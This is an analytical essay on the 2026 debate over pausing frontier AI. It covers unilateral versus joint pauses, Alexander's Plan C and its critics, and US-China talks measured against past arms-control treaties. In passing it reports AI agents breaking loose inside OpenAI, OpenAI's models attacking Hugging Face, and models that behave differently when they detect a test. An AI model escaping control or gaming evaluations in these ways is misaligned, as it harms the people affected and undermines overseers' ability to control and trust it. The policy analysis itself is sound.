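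The dialogue is about countries, but it was much easier to find people who wanted a single company to stop. In September 2025 an activist, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and called on the company to stop immediately, whatever its competitors were doing. Until February 2026, Anthropic itself promised to pause if its models became too dangerous. Alexander had said in his 2023 summary that he might support a unilateral American pause if it was small enough to keep America ahead. He could reply, probably correctly, that nobody who warns about losing to China has such a small pause in mind.

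A more careful Supporter would have said that hardly any prominent campaigner wanted America to stop for years while China continued. That is still a good answer to the Opponent, who keeps describing a pause of that kind.

### The data centre bill

On 25 March 2026, the day Alexander published the dialogue, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that fits the Opponent's description better than any of these appeals. It would halt the construction of new AI data centres in the United States, regardless of what China did, until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the harms that worry the sponsors, including unsafe AI, lost jobs, higher electricity bills and environmental damage.

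The bill would also ban the export of computing hardware to countries without similar rules. This would keep American companies from building the same data centres in countries with looser rules, and would give governments that want American chips a reason to adopt similar rules without any negotiation. But it would do little to restrain China, because China makes some of its own chips and American export controls already block it from getting many of the best ones.

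The bill is therefore unilateral, although it isn't quite a pause. Companies could keep training new models in their existing data centres, and the bill's effect would grow over the following years as they ran short of computing power. The objection that China would keep building applies to this bill.

Sanders had been calling for such a moratorium since December 2025, before Alexander wrote the dialogue, so he was a possible answer to the Supporter's challenge to name a person who wanted America to act alone. Alexander could fairly say that a halt to construction was a different proposal, but readers who saw the dialogue and the news about the bill in the same week could understandably confuse the two.

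Many people outside the AI safety movement would like AI to slow down but have never considered whether China must slow down too. In October 2026, josefely (2026) wrote *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* for friends like this, who knew little about AI safety but wanted a slowdown because of ordinary worries such as losing jobs to machines. The post explains why a unilateral slowdown would not work and how hard a joint one would be. It cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early that month, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Some of the 64% would presumably have answered differently if the question had mentioned other countries, but it did not, so the poll cannot show how many.

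### Plan C

Alexander published *Against SURA* on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and it covers three demands on those who take the alignment problem seriously. Companies must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees must resign, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. Countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect China or somebody else to carry on. Alexander adds that SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

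He does have such a plan, but his first choice is still a global pause, preferably for decades. In this post he calls any attempt at one "Plan A", including the complete shutdown that the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Plan C is for a world where that attempt fails.

Under Plan C, the companies that care about alignment start by getting as far ahead of the others as they can. When their models are on the brink of superintelligence, they agree among themselves to pause. The pause lasts as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't care about alignment, which might be six months or only two. They spend it on alignment research, then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before the careless company would have released its own. Alexander calls this "burning the lead". He admits the plan is dangerous but can't think of a better one for a world without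 a global pause.

The lead is most useful at the last moment because researchers would then have the most advanced models to study, and those models could perhaps help with the work. A company that stopped for six months today would have weaker models to study. The idea comes from the Surgical Pause of the 2023 debate, but a few companies would stop together instead of just one.

SURA would ruin Plan C, which needs careful companies to be in front and to have good alignment teams when the time comes. If those companies stop now, they will not be in front, and if their alignment researchers resign, nobody will be there to use the lead. According to Alexander, people who propose SURA are giving up Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

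Alexander says that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause very unlikely and prepared for something like Plan C. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, people in AI safety put more effort into getting a pause. He thinks they were right to do so, but that "the pendulum has swung too far" since. He says newcomers have never heard of Plan C or suspect that it is a trick to speed up AI, while longtime members act as if someone refuted it long ago.

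A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% under a global pause, 60% if careless companies win the race, and 40% if careful ones win it and carry out Plan C. Suppose also that the chance of a global pause is 10%, which is within the range the AI Futures Project gives for something like its own plan. Working for a pause while keeping Plan C in reserve then carries a risk of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 40%, or 37%. If SURA destroyed Plan C completely, it would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 46% to keep the risk the same.

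Now suppose that Plan C is nearly hopeless and careful companies would reduce the risk only from 60% to 55%. SURA would then break even by raising the chance of a pause from 10% to 19%. People who expect Plan C to fail have little to lose by stopping now. The two sides can't settle the matter by estimating how much good resignations do until they agree on how much safer a careful company would be.

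### Decker's support for Alexander

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agreed with Alexander two days later in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). Decker thinks AI companies can reduce the risk by taking expensive precautions, such as closer monitoring during training, but only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders stopped, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post. Decker says the sponsorship didn't influence it.

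He would not pause yet, mainly because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in at least the next three years. He argues that an AI that wiped out humanity would not survive, because there are too few robots to keep its machines running. He also thinks the huge cost of training rules out an explosion in capability. He thinks OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse now looks silly, and expects people to feel the same about a pause spent on the models of 2026.

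If he is right about the three years, stopping now would waste the lead even under Plan C. But the argument about robots applies only to an AI that cares about its own survival. Decker himself says AI might cause a catastrophe through biological weapons or a false alarm of nuclear attack, though he considers both unlikely.

Decker also worries that SURA damages trust. If campaigners say that no decent person would work for an AI company, the companies will conclude that nothing would satisfy the campaigners and will treat every warning as a tactic, like a ceasefire request from an army caught off guard. This could plausibly harm the chances of a global pause as well as Plan C. The companies' heads have publicly supported some kind of slowdown, and campaigners might lose that support by condemning all the companies' employees.

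Decker's last argument is that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has been solved, so a pause until then would never end. Alexander can't make much use of this argument, because it also counts against Plan C. That plan ends with a company releasing a superintelligence after a few months' work because it has run out of time, and the company would know even less about whether alignment had been solved. Decker himself concludes that people will have to settle for alignment being "solved enough", as they do with understanding one another's speech. A government could end a pause on the same basis.

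### A stop that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, complained that Alexander had attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause and had admitted this deep into his own post. Irving proposed a better version, in which a leading company would announce that it had stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable. Its staff would move to alignment and to improving products. If other companies did not pause in response, the company would resume training.

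Most of Alexander's objections don't apply to this version. The company keeps its employees and its income, and more of its people work on alignment than before. Its lead shrinks by at most the time it waits. A company with a six-month lead that waited two months would still have four months left to use later, or slightly more if its rivals had been copying its progress and had nothing new to copy. Alexander could still object that the two months would have been more useful at the end.

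Irving also thinks such a stop would be easier to define than a joint one. Rivals pausing together need a rule that fits all of them, even though they organise their research differently. A company acting alone can decide which of its own teams and projects to stop. It could offer to adjust the definition later, as other companies and governments joined.

Irving's most original argument is about the kind of conditional promise that the San Francisco marchers requested. Alexander had assumed that a company would always find it easier to promise to stop if the others did than to stop first. Irving disagrees, because a company that stops first only has to make a decision about its own work, while one that makes the promise must later decide whether the others have stopped. It might have to judge whether a competitor that has released nothing for six months has really paused, and how that competitor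 will respond to the company's next move. The evidence would be ambiguous, and Irving does not think companies tend to act on ambiguous evidence.

He is right that a promise may be worth very little. If the evidence is never good enough, the company can keep its promise and go on training forever. But his own plan needs a similar judgement later, when the company has to decide whether the others have followed. By then its investors would be impatient, and if the answer were unclear, it would probably resume training. The advantage of stopping first is that the company stops training before the argument about evidence begins, and rivals who said they would pause if someone else did would have to explain why they hadn't.

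Although Irving calls this a unilateral pause, it is conditional, because it ends if the others don't follow. Alexander's definition of SURA requires people to stop whether or not others do. Irving's complaint therefore resembles the Supporter's complaint about the Opponent, except that Alexander stated clearly which version he was attacking. Whether his attack was unfair depends on how many people held that version.

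### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should start by stopping, and ideally tell others to stop too. He says anyone who wants to continue needs "a damn good reason". He also considers many of the arguments in Alexander's post poor by Alexander's own standards.

Mowshowitz and Alexander still agree on a good deal. Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well not happen, that many of the futures in which humanity survives involve something like Plan C, and that people should prepare for both. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he objects that what is true of the world as a whole may not be true of each person in it. If thousands of people are working on the problem, some can campaign while others stay inside the companies, and one person's decision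 to leave does not rule out Plan C.

He similarly distinguishes extreme from moderate versions of SURA. If every careful company closed tomorrow, Plan C would no longer be possible. But a few more resignations, or somewhat more pressure on a company to slow down, might easily help both plans. Raising public awareness, for instance, could lead to a treaty and also make a company's directors take alignment more seriously. He finds it hard to say whether the effect on Plan C would be good or bad, but he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help on balance.

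This weakens the calculation above, which was based on SURA destroying Plan C entirely. A campaign that only slightly reduced Plan C's chances would need to achieve much less to be worthwhile. But this doesn't help anyone who defends the demands as Alexander wrote them, since those apply to every careful company and every employee.

According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only if some combination of four things is true: alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, racing is evil whatever its consequences, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help to get a pause. Mowshowitz answers that the list is incomplete, so SURA might be a good idea even if all four were false. He also thinks each has some merit. He is very unsure how hard alignment will be, but he believes that advancing capabilities shortens the time available and that building something that might kill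 everyone is wrong on its face.

He is more confident about resignations, and says that people who quit a major company while raising the alarm obviously have an effect. Recent evidence mildly supports him. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Amodei called for a slowdown, but he gave other reasons, so nobody can say how much the resignation mattered. People who stayed have had an effect too. The employees' letter of July 2026 attracted attention because more than a thousand of its signers still worked at the companies.

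### Pausing first to persuade China

In his response to Amodei, Lifland proposed something similar for governments. America would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement, such as Plan A or the complete shutdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, while using other means to slow China down.

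An offer to negotiate requires little sacrifice, so China might doubt that it is sincere. China's commerce ministry had already called Amodei's slowdown plan a product of Cold War thinking, and Chinese officials could suspect that any American proposal for a pause was meant to preserve the American lead. Stopping first is more believable because a country that was only pretending to want an agreement would be unlikely to give up months of that lead to get one.

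Giving up some of the lead is also the plan's main drawback. If America is six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues estimate, it cannot pause for long before losing its whole lead. China might prolong the talks for that reason. As it caught up, it would also need an agreement less, so the pause could weaken America's position in the negotiations it was supposed to help. Lifland's plan seems to require a date or warning sign at which America would stop waiting, and choosing one would be difficult with both sides bluffing.

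Countries that stopped nuclear tests on their own have had mixed success in getting rivals to follow. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would hold no more tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries held none, and less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests and invited the Americans to do the same. They refused, and the Soviet Union began testing again in February 1987. The pause lost it some time but didn't change the Cold War's balance of power. A pause in AI would be riskier, because the technology changes much faster than warheads did and a rival's training run is harder to detect from abroad than an explosion in the atmosphere.

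Lifland's plan is compatible with much of Alexander's. His fallback is one of several that Alexander combined under the name Plan C, so Lifland would use part of the lead for diplomacy and keep the rest for a race. They disagree about whether the early months of diplomacy are worth the lead they use up. If alignment needs many years, as Lifland expects, using a lead of two to six months at the end would not achieve much, and America loses little by using some of it to seek an agreement that could last longer.

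### Buterin, Alexander and Pace

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the most personal reply on 28 November. He had admired Alexander since his teens and thought Plan C was the opposite of what Alexander used to believe. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) compared Plan C with a post on X by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted his own side to dominate. Buterin wrote that the two plans were nearly the same, despite their quite different tones. In both, people who trust their own intentions hurry to build a dangerous technology before somebody worse can.

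Buterin took his standard from Alexander's essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", which calls logical argument an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and calls violence and rhetoric symmetric, because they work equally well for anyone. A lead in AI seems to be symmetric. A company in Beijing that trusted its own intentions could adopt Plan C word for word, with the American companies as the careless rivals. If everybody who felt responsible enough to win tried to win, there would be a race. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and he traces the change to a Bay Area scene that used to think in terms of a large coalition and has begun to think in terms of a small one.

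His comparison leaves out the important fact that Plan C depends on the companies pausing when the danger is greatest, whereas an ordinary nationalist doesn't intend to stop. This difference matters only if the companies would really pause. They would be giving up the most valuable months any company had ever had, relying on an agreement with competitors that no government would enforce. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause, and Mowshowitz thinks it isn't pursuing Alexander's plans well. Buterin's suspicion seems reasonable on this point.

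Alexander answered on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces the part of his answer about bargaining. He repeated that he wanted a mutual pause among governments or, failing that, among the most careful companies. He accepted that the companies might not go through with it, but he had never said that people who tried for a bargain and failed should then press the better side to surrender.

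Alexander gives four analogies. He thinks both American political parties are bad, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not ask them to abandon an election halfway through. He considers war evil, but would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons together, but would not want any of them to disarm while its enemies stay armed. He hates Twitter, but thinks dishonest people would dominate it if all the honest ones left. He concedes that none of these analogies is perfect, but prefers them to hearing people repeatedly ask why opponents of the doom machine are building it.

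Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, offered his own analogies on 3 December. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. In another, a new social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and some people build an equally deadly competitor, promising to make it safe once everyone has joined. Pace asks whether you should join the competitor or condemn both. In the last, an employee's company used to work on AI safety but is now building a doomsday device too, arguing that its staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

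The two lists differ in how dangerous the better side is. A Ukrainian victory would not destroy Ukraine, and a Democratic president would not be a slightly safer version of the catastrophe voters wanted to avoid. In Pace's examples, the better side is building what everyone fears and asking to be trusted with it. This is closer to the situation of an AI company, whose own success could kill everyone. Of Alexander's examples, the nuclear one is the closest, but a country can keep nuclear weapons without using them, whereas Plan C ends with a release.

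But Pace's Mexican example makes his own side's choice too easy, because the reader is the government and can arrest both groups. Alexander wrote Plan C for a world in which no government will stop anyone. If nobody can arrest the cartels, condemning the citizens' militia might let the cartels take over the country, and the reader would have to consider how likely the militia was to keep its word. Pace's last example avoids this problem, because the employee has no power over either company. Even there, an employee who could make the device much less likely to go off might have a reason to stay. The example is persuasive mostly because Pace says the staff are only "slightly smarter about safety".

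### Whether opinion moved

Alexander's claim of a consensus is at least as hard to defend as his "almost nobody". By Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander said that rationalists and effective altruists now had a consensus in favour of SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Mowshowitz replied that they had not even agreed to concentrate on a global pause. Katja Grace's acquaintances do not sound like supporters of SURA either. She wrote on 10 November that the sophisticated position among them seemed to be to worry about regulating AI too much. She thought this was a bad mistake, because the harm from too little regulation would be far greater. She also disagreed with people who regarded the public as a wild god that nobody should wake.

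LessWrong's readers gave *Against SURA* a score of 515 and Irving's reply 438. Members often vote for posts they disagree with, so the scores don't measure agreement, but a community with a settled view would probably have given an attack on it a lower score. Irving's reply defended a milder position than SURA, since his company would resume training if the others refused to stop.

Alexander was probably right about the mood. Pace wrote that he was standing up against many people, some of whom he respected, who found his position "deeply distasteful and morally wrong". Even if these people disagreed about what a country should do about China, they could agree that it was wrong to work for a company racing to build superintelligence, and two of SURA's three demands concern companies and their employees.

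Events between March and October gave people who had thought there was time to wait for China good reason to change their minds. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which reviews the year since the book came out, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached the hacking ability of a national intelligence service by March. AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the public learned in August that the episode had been much worse than the company first implied.

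Mowshowitz may have changed his position. In March he found Alexander's Opponent mostly realistic and did not want a pause yet. In November he told people who build dangerous AI to stop. The two positions are compatible, because the first is about government policy and the second is about a person's own job, but the emphasis is different.

The autumn dispute therefore doesn't refute what the Supporter said in March. The evidence against that claim is earlier, and comes from PauseAI's advice to individual countries, a hunger striker's demand on one company, and a bill that two famous politicians announced on the day the dialogue appeared. None of these shows that a unilateral pause was the movement's main goal in March, but together they show that more than "almost nobody" was calling for one.

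One of Alexander's readers had suspected that supporters of a joint pause would ask America to stop even if China refused. SURA's supporters would do that, as Alexander describes them, but Lifland and Alexander would not. Alexander had also kept the Supporter's promise to criticise anyone who asked for this.

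## Whether the two governments would agree and keep to it

In Alexander's dialogue, the Supporter gives three reasons for hope: talks with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well, Xi Jinping has expressed some concern about AI, and China is losing the race. All three are partly true, and the two governments' meetings since March 2026 provide better evidence than Alexander had.

### Talks among scientists and officials

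Alexander was probably thinking of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others signed a statement with five red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A joint pause could use nearly the same wording to define its trigger. In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and asked governments to agree on global red lines that they could verify.

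The talks succeeded in getting scientists from rival countries to agree on what to fear. But the scientists spoke only for themselves, and neither statement asked for a halt to frontier training. Western and Soviet scientists held similar meetings, the Pugwash conferences, from 1957. Historians give those meetings some credit for the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, which is encouraging, although the treaty came fifteen years after the first conference.

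The Supporter doesn't mention that American and Chinese officials had also met. They discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither government had announced a plan to let a computer launch its missiles.

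### Chinese statements about losing control

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI brought risks China had never faced, and asked for early-warning and emergency systems. The Supporter seems right to describe Xi's concern as "nothing super-strong", but it is a stretch to say that Xi stressed alignment. Chinese officials usually say that AI must be "controllable", which can mean that it does what its developers intend or that it does not embarrass the Party.

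The Supporter adds that Xi has done more than the American government. That is unfair to Biden, who in 2023 ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but even his administration's AI Action Plan recommended research on controlling AI systems.

A stronger Chinese warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) summarises the essay as warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Party journals do not print such things carelessly, so an official who shares the worry can now say so with less risk. However,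 some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and the essay does not call for slowing down.

Most of the evidence suggests that Chinese policy favours going faster. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Douthat (2026), in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that the biggest anxiety about AI in China was falling behind. Officials and companies there talk less than Americans do about building a machine that can do everything, and more about cheap models, robots and everyday uses. A pause could therefore do China less harm, because it could keep putting existing models to use. But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent it.

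The companies may be changing faster than the government. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. The Supporter quotes David Krueger's remark that China has shown more interest in "slowing down and regulating". Krueger is right that China regulates more. Its companies must register their models with the government and obey censorship rules, but none of this is meant to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

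### The size of the American lead

In May 2026 Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were three to nine months behind the best American ones, depending on who had released a model most recently. Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months is in the middle of that range. The gap may have narrowed by October. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

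The percentages exaggerate how much China has caught up. Many benchmarks have become easy for the best models, and when both countries' models score close to 100, the scores can't be far apart. If an American model gets 95 questions out of 100 right and a Chinese one gets 92, the Chinese model scores only about 3% lower but makes 60% more mistakes. Benchmarks also leave out any models the companies have not released. Still, Chan's estimate doesn't depend on percentages, and it suggests an American lead of less than a year.

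The lead in chips is much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy and gave no figure, but his view fits Alexander's report that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in production. Chan explained that it takes so long because American export controls cut China off from much of the supply chain behind Nvidia's chips, including TSMC and ASML, and Chinese engineers have to replace it. But China is building power plants quickly, while American companies struggle to find enough electricity for the chips they have.

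People can therefore disagree about how the AI race will end. China looks nearly level to those who compare models, but those who compare chips expect America to pull away as computing power matters more.

### Who would gain from a freeze

In his Astral Codex Ten post about Plan A, Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's view that China would accept an agreement partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". A simple calculation shows what must be true for this argument to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 1 to a country, a tie 0.5, and losing 0, and that a catastrophe leaves both countries with 0. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 40% in a race and 10% under a pause.

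The pause is then worth 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, to each country. If America has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to America and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to China. China would sign, but America would refuse unless it put its chance of winning below 75%. If neither government feared a catastrophe, the pause would be worth 0.5, and whichever country was ahead would prefer to race.

China's position behind America in the race is thus a reason to hope that China would agree to a pause, but to doubt that America would. Bessent's remarks fit that doubt. He said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A danger that both governments believe in could bring them to sign, so the *Qiushi* essay matters more than China's place in the race.

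America could also ask for better terms than a tie. Suppose the agreement let it keep part of its lead, making the pause worth 0.7 to America and 0.3 to China before counting the risk of catastrophe. Multiplying by 0.9 to account for that risk gives 0.63 and 0.27, so both countries do better than by racing. Negotiators might get this result by having each country stop roughly where it is. Plan A's shared ceiling would instead let China catch up with America, which is better for China but harder to persuade Washington to accept.

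But countries that are behind in an arms race have often refused to stop. In 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer, turned him down. China denounced the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a way to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and exploded its first bomb the following year. Both governments expected to catch up, and a freeze would have prevented that.

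China might see an AI pause in the same way. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Pakistan warned at the United Nations in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organisation to poorer countries as a way to share AI, and it would have trouble explaining to them why it had helped America freeze the ranking of the leaders in AI.

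A pause on training alone would suit China better, because it could still catch up in chips. China already seems willing to wait for its own chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, but Bessent said they had ordered very few as China tried to build its own supply. If he is right about the reason, China is accepting slower progress now to gain independence later, and a pause would reduce how much progress it gives up by waiting. Washington could insist on joint control of new chips, as in Plan A, but then China would have to let American auditors into Huawei, its main designer of AI chips, and SMIC, its main manufacturer. If China wants independence in chips, that would be the hardest term for it to accept.

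### The meetings of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, seven weeks after Alexander published the dialogue. In a commentary soon afterwards, Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. But Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote that the two leaders had talked about guardrails but signed nothing.

The two governments tried again in September, two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks that also covered AI, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries, apparently not counting Geneva. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents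 that affected national security.

Trump, meanwhile, was telling the public that he wanted no restrictions. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg noticed that the administration's public statements did not match its private diplomacy. This could be a good sign, because a government that meant to do nothing would hardly need a channel with its main rival. But Trump will find it harder to sign an agreement to control AI after telling his supporters that such controls are a globalist scheme.

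At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese wrote "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about superintelligence in Alexander's sense. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put the next round in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although the leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

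Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. People have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty on nuclear tests followed that summer, but Washington and Moscow took nine years to agree on any limit on missiles. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

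Specialists expected little more from the dialogue at first. At a Brookings event in October, which China Daily covered, Sheehan hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested that the two countries compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not yet the right framework. He thought the two governments saw the risks too differently and lacked the data that negotiators would need.

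Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls, including on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned during the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

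The Chinese account of the meeting mentions no such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on its safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The article doesn't include Trump's reply. The wording about human control is three years old, so it can't show that Xi had become more worried.

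Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans would always take part in military decisions involving AI. But in one version he said it covered "any military decisions", and in the other only major military operations. The difference is large, because a drone that chooses its own target makes a military decision without launching a major operation. The Chinese account does not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

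To negotiate a pause, the governments would have to send people with authority to offer limits on frontier training, and nothing they announced in 2026 gives anyone that authority. Each country would use the incident channel to tell the other about an accident after it had happened. The military understanding, if China shares it, restricts how armies use AI but doesn't limit the capability of the systems companies build. The dialogue is the most useful of the three for a pause, because officials could raise the subject there without first creating a new forum. Chan thought it mattered that the Chinese leadership had given its officials a "green light" to talk.

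These steps do support the Supporter's more modest suggestion, that the two countries prepare a framework in case a warning shot changes their minds. The attack on Hugging Face was a small warning shot, and within about two months the two governments had agreed to tell each other about the next one, but had not agreed to do anything to prevent it.

### How earlier agreements ended

Alexander used the START treaties and the Iran deal to argue that a pause could not last many decades. A longer list of nuclear agreements gives a better idea of what usually ends them.

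| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement on missiles | 1972–1977 | Its five-year term ran out, though both sides kept observing it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew in order to build missile defences |
| SALT II | Never | The Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan; the United States abandoned its limits in 1986 |
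| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Its fifteen-year term ran out |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and it expired three years later |
| Iran nuclear agreement | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew |

Four of the seven lasted at least fifteen years. Fifteen years is longer than Plan A needs but may not be long enough for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The seven are also famous agreements that were successfully reached, so a new one might well do worse.

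Secret cheating ended at most one of these agreements, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. More often a government left openly, or refused to continue because of a dispute over something else, such as Afghanistan or Ukraine. For America and China, that dispute would most likely be over Taiwan. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to the island, and in Shenzhen Xi raised Taiwan again, warning Trump to avoid major disruptions. Even if inspectors found every hidden chip in China, a dispute over Taiwan could still end a pause agreement.

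SALT also shows how a freeze can fail to stop a buildup. The interim agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, so both countries added thousands of warheads to their missiles during the 1970s. An agreement that limited computing power but not research would leave a similar loophole.

How long negotiations took is at least as discouraging. The SALT talks began in November 1969 and produced the first agreement in May 1972. If talks about AI took as long, the companies could train several new generations of models before anybody signed, and the country that was behind could catch up or fall too far behind to do so. Drafting a framework in advance would save some of that time.

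### Whether each could trust the other

People who doubt a joint pause mostly ask whether China would keep it. They have some reason to. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. American officials said the thefts fell for a while and then picked up again. China has no independent press or opposition to expose a secret programme, and a Chinese researcher who reported one to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk. But the Party's control over the country would also help if the leadership wanted to comply. Chan describes Chinese AI companies as fairly free to compete, but under a Party that sets the rules and can punish companies that break them. Beijing could probably stop a disobedient company faster than Washington could.

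Chinese officials have equally good reasons to doubt America. Alexander does not mention that it was America that left the Iran agreement. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its main commitments. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year before it began to exceed them. America also left the missile defence treaty without claiming that Russia had broken it.

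American policy on AI has changed quickly too. Besides cancelling Biden's order, the Trump administration has allowed sales of advanced chips to China and also tightened the controls on them. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably doubt that the United States would keep to a ten-year pause, since at least two presidential elections would fall within it. The pause could become a formal treaty with the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but the missile defence agreement was also a ratified treaty, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it with six months' notice.

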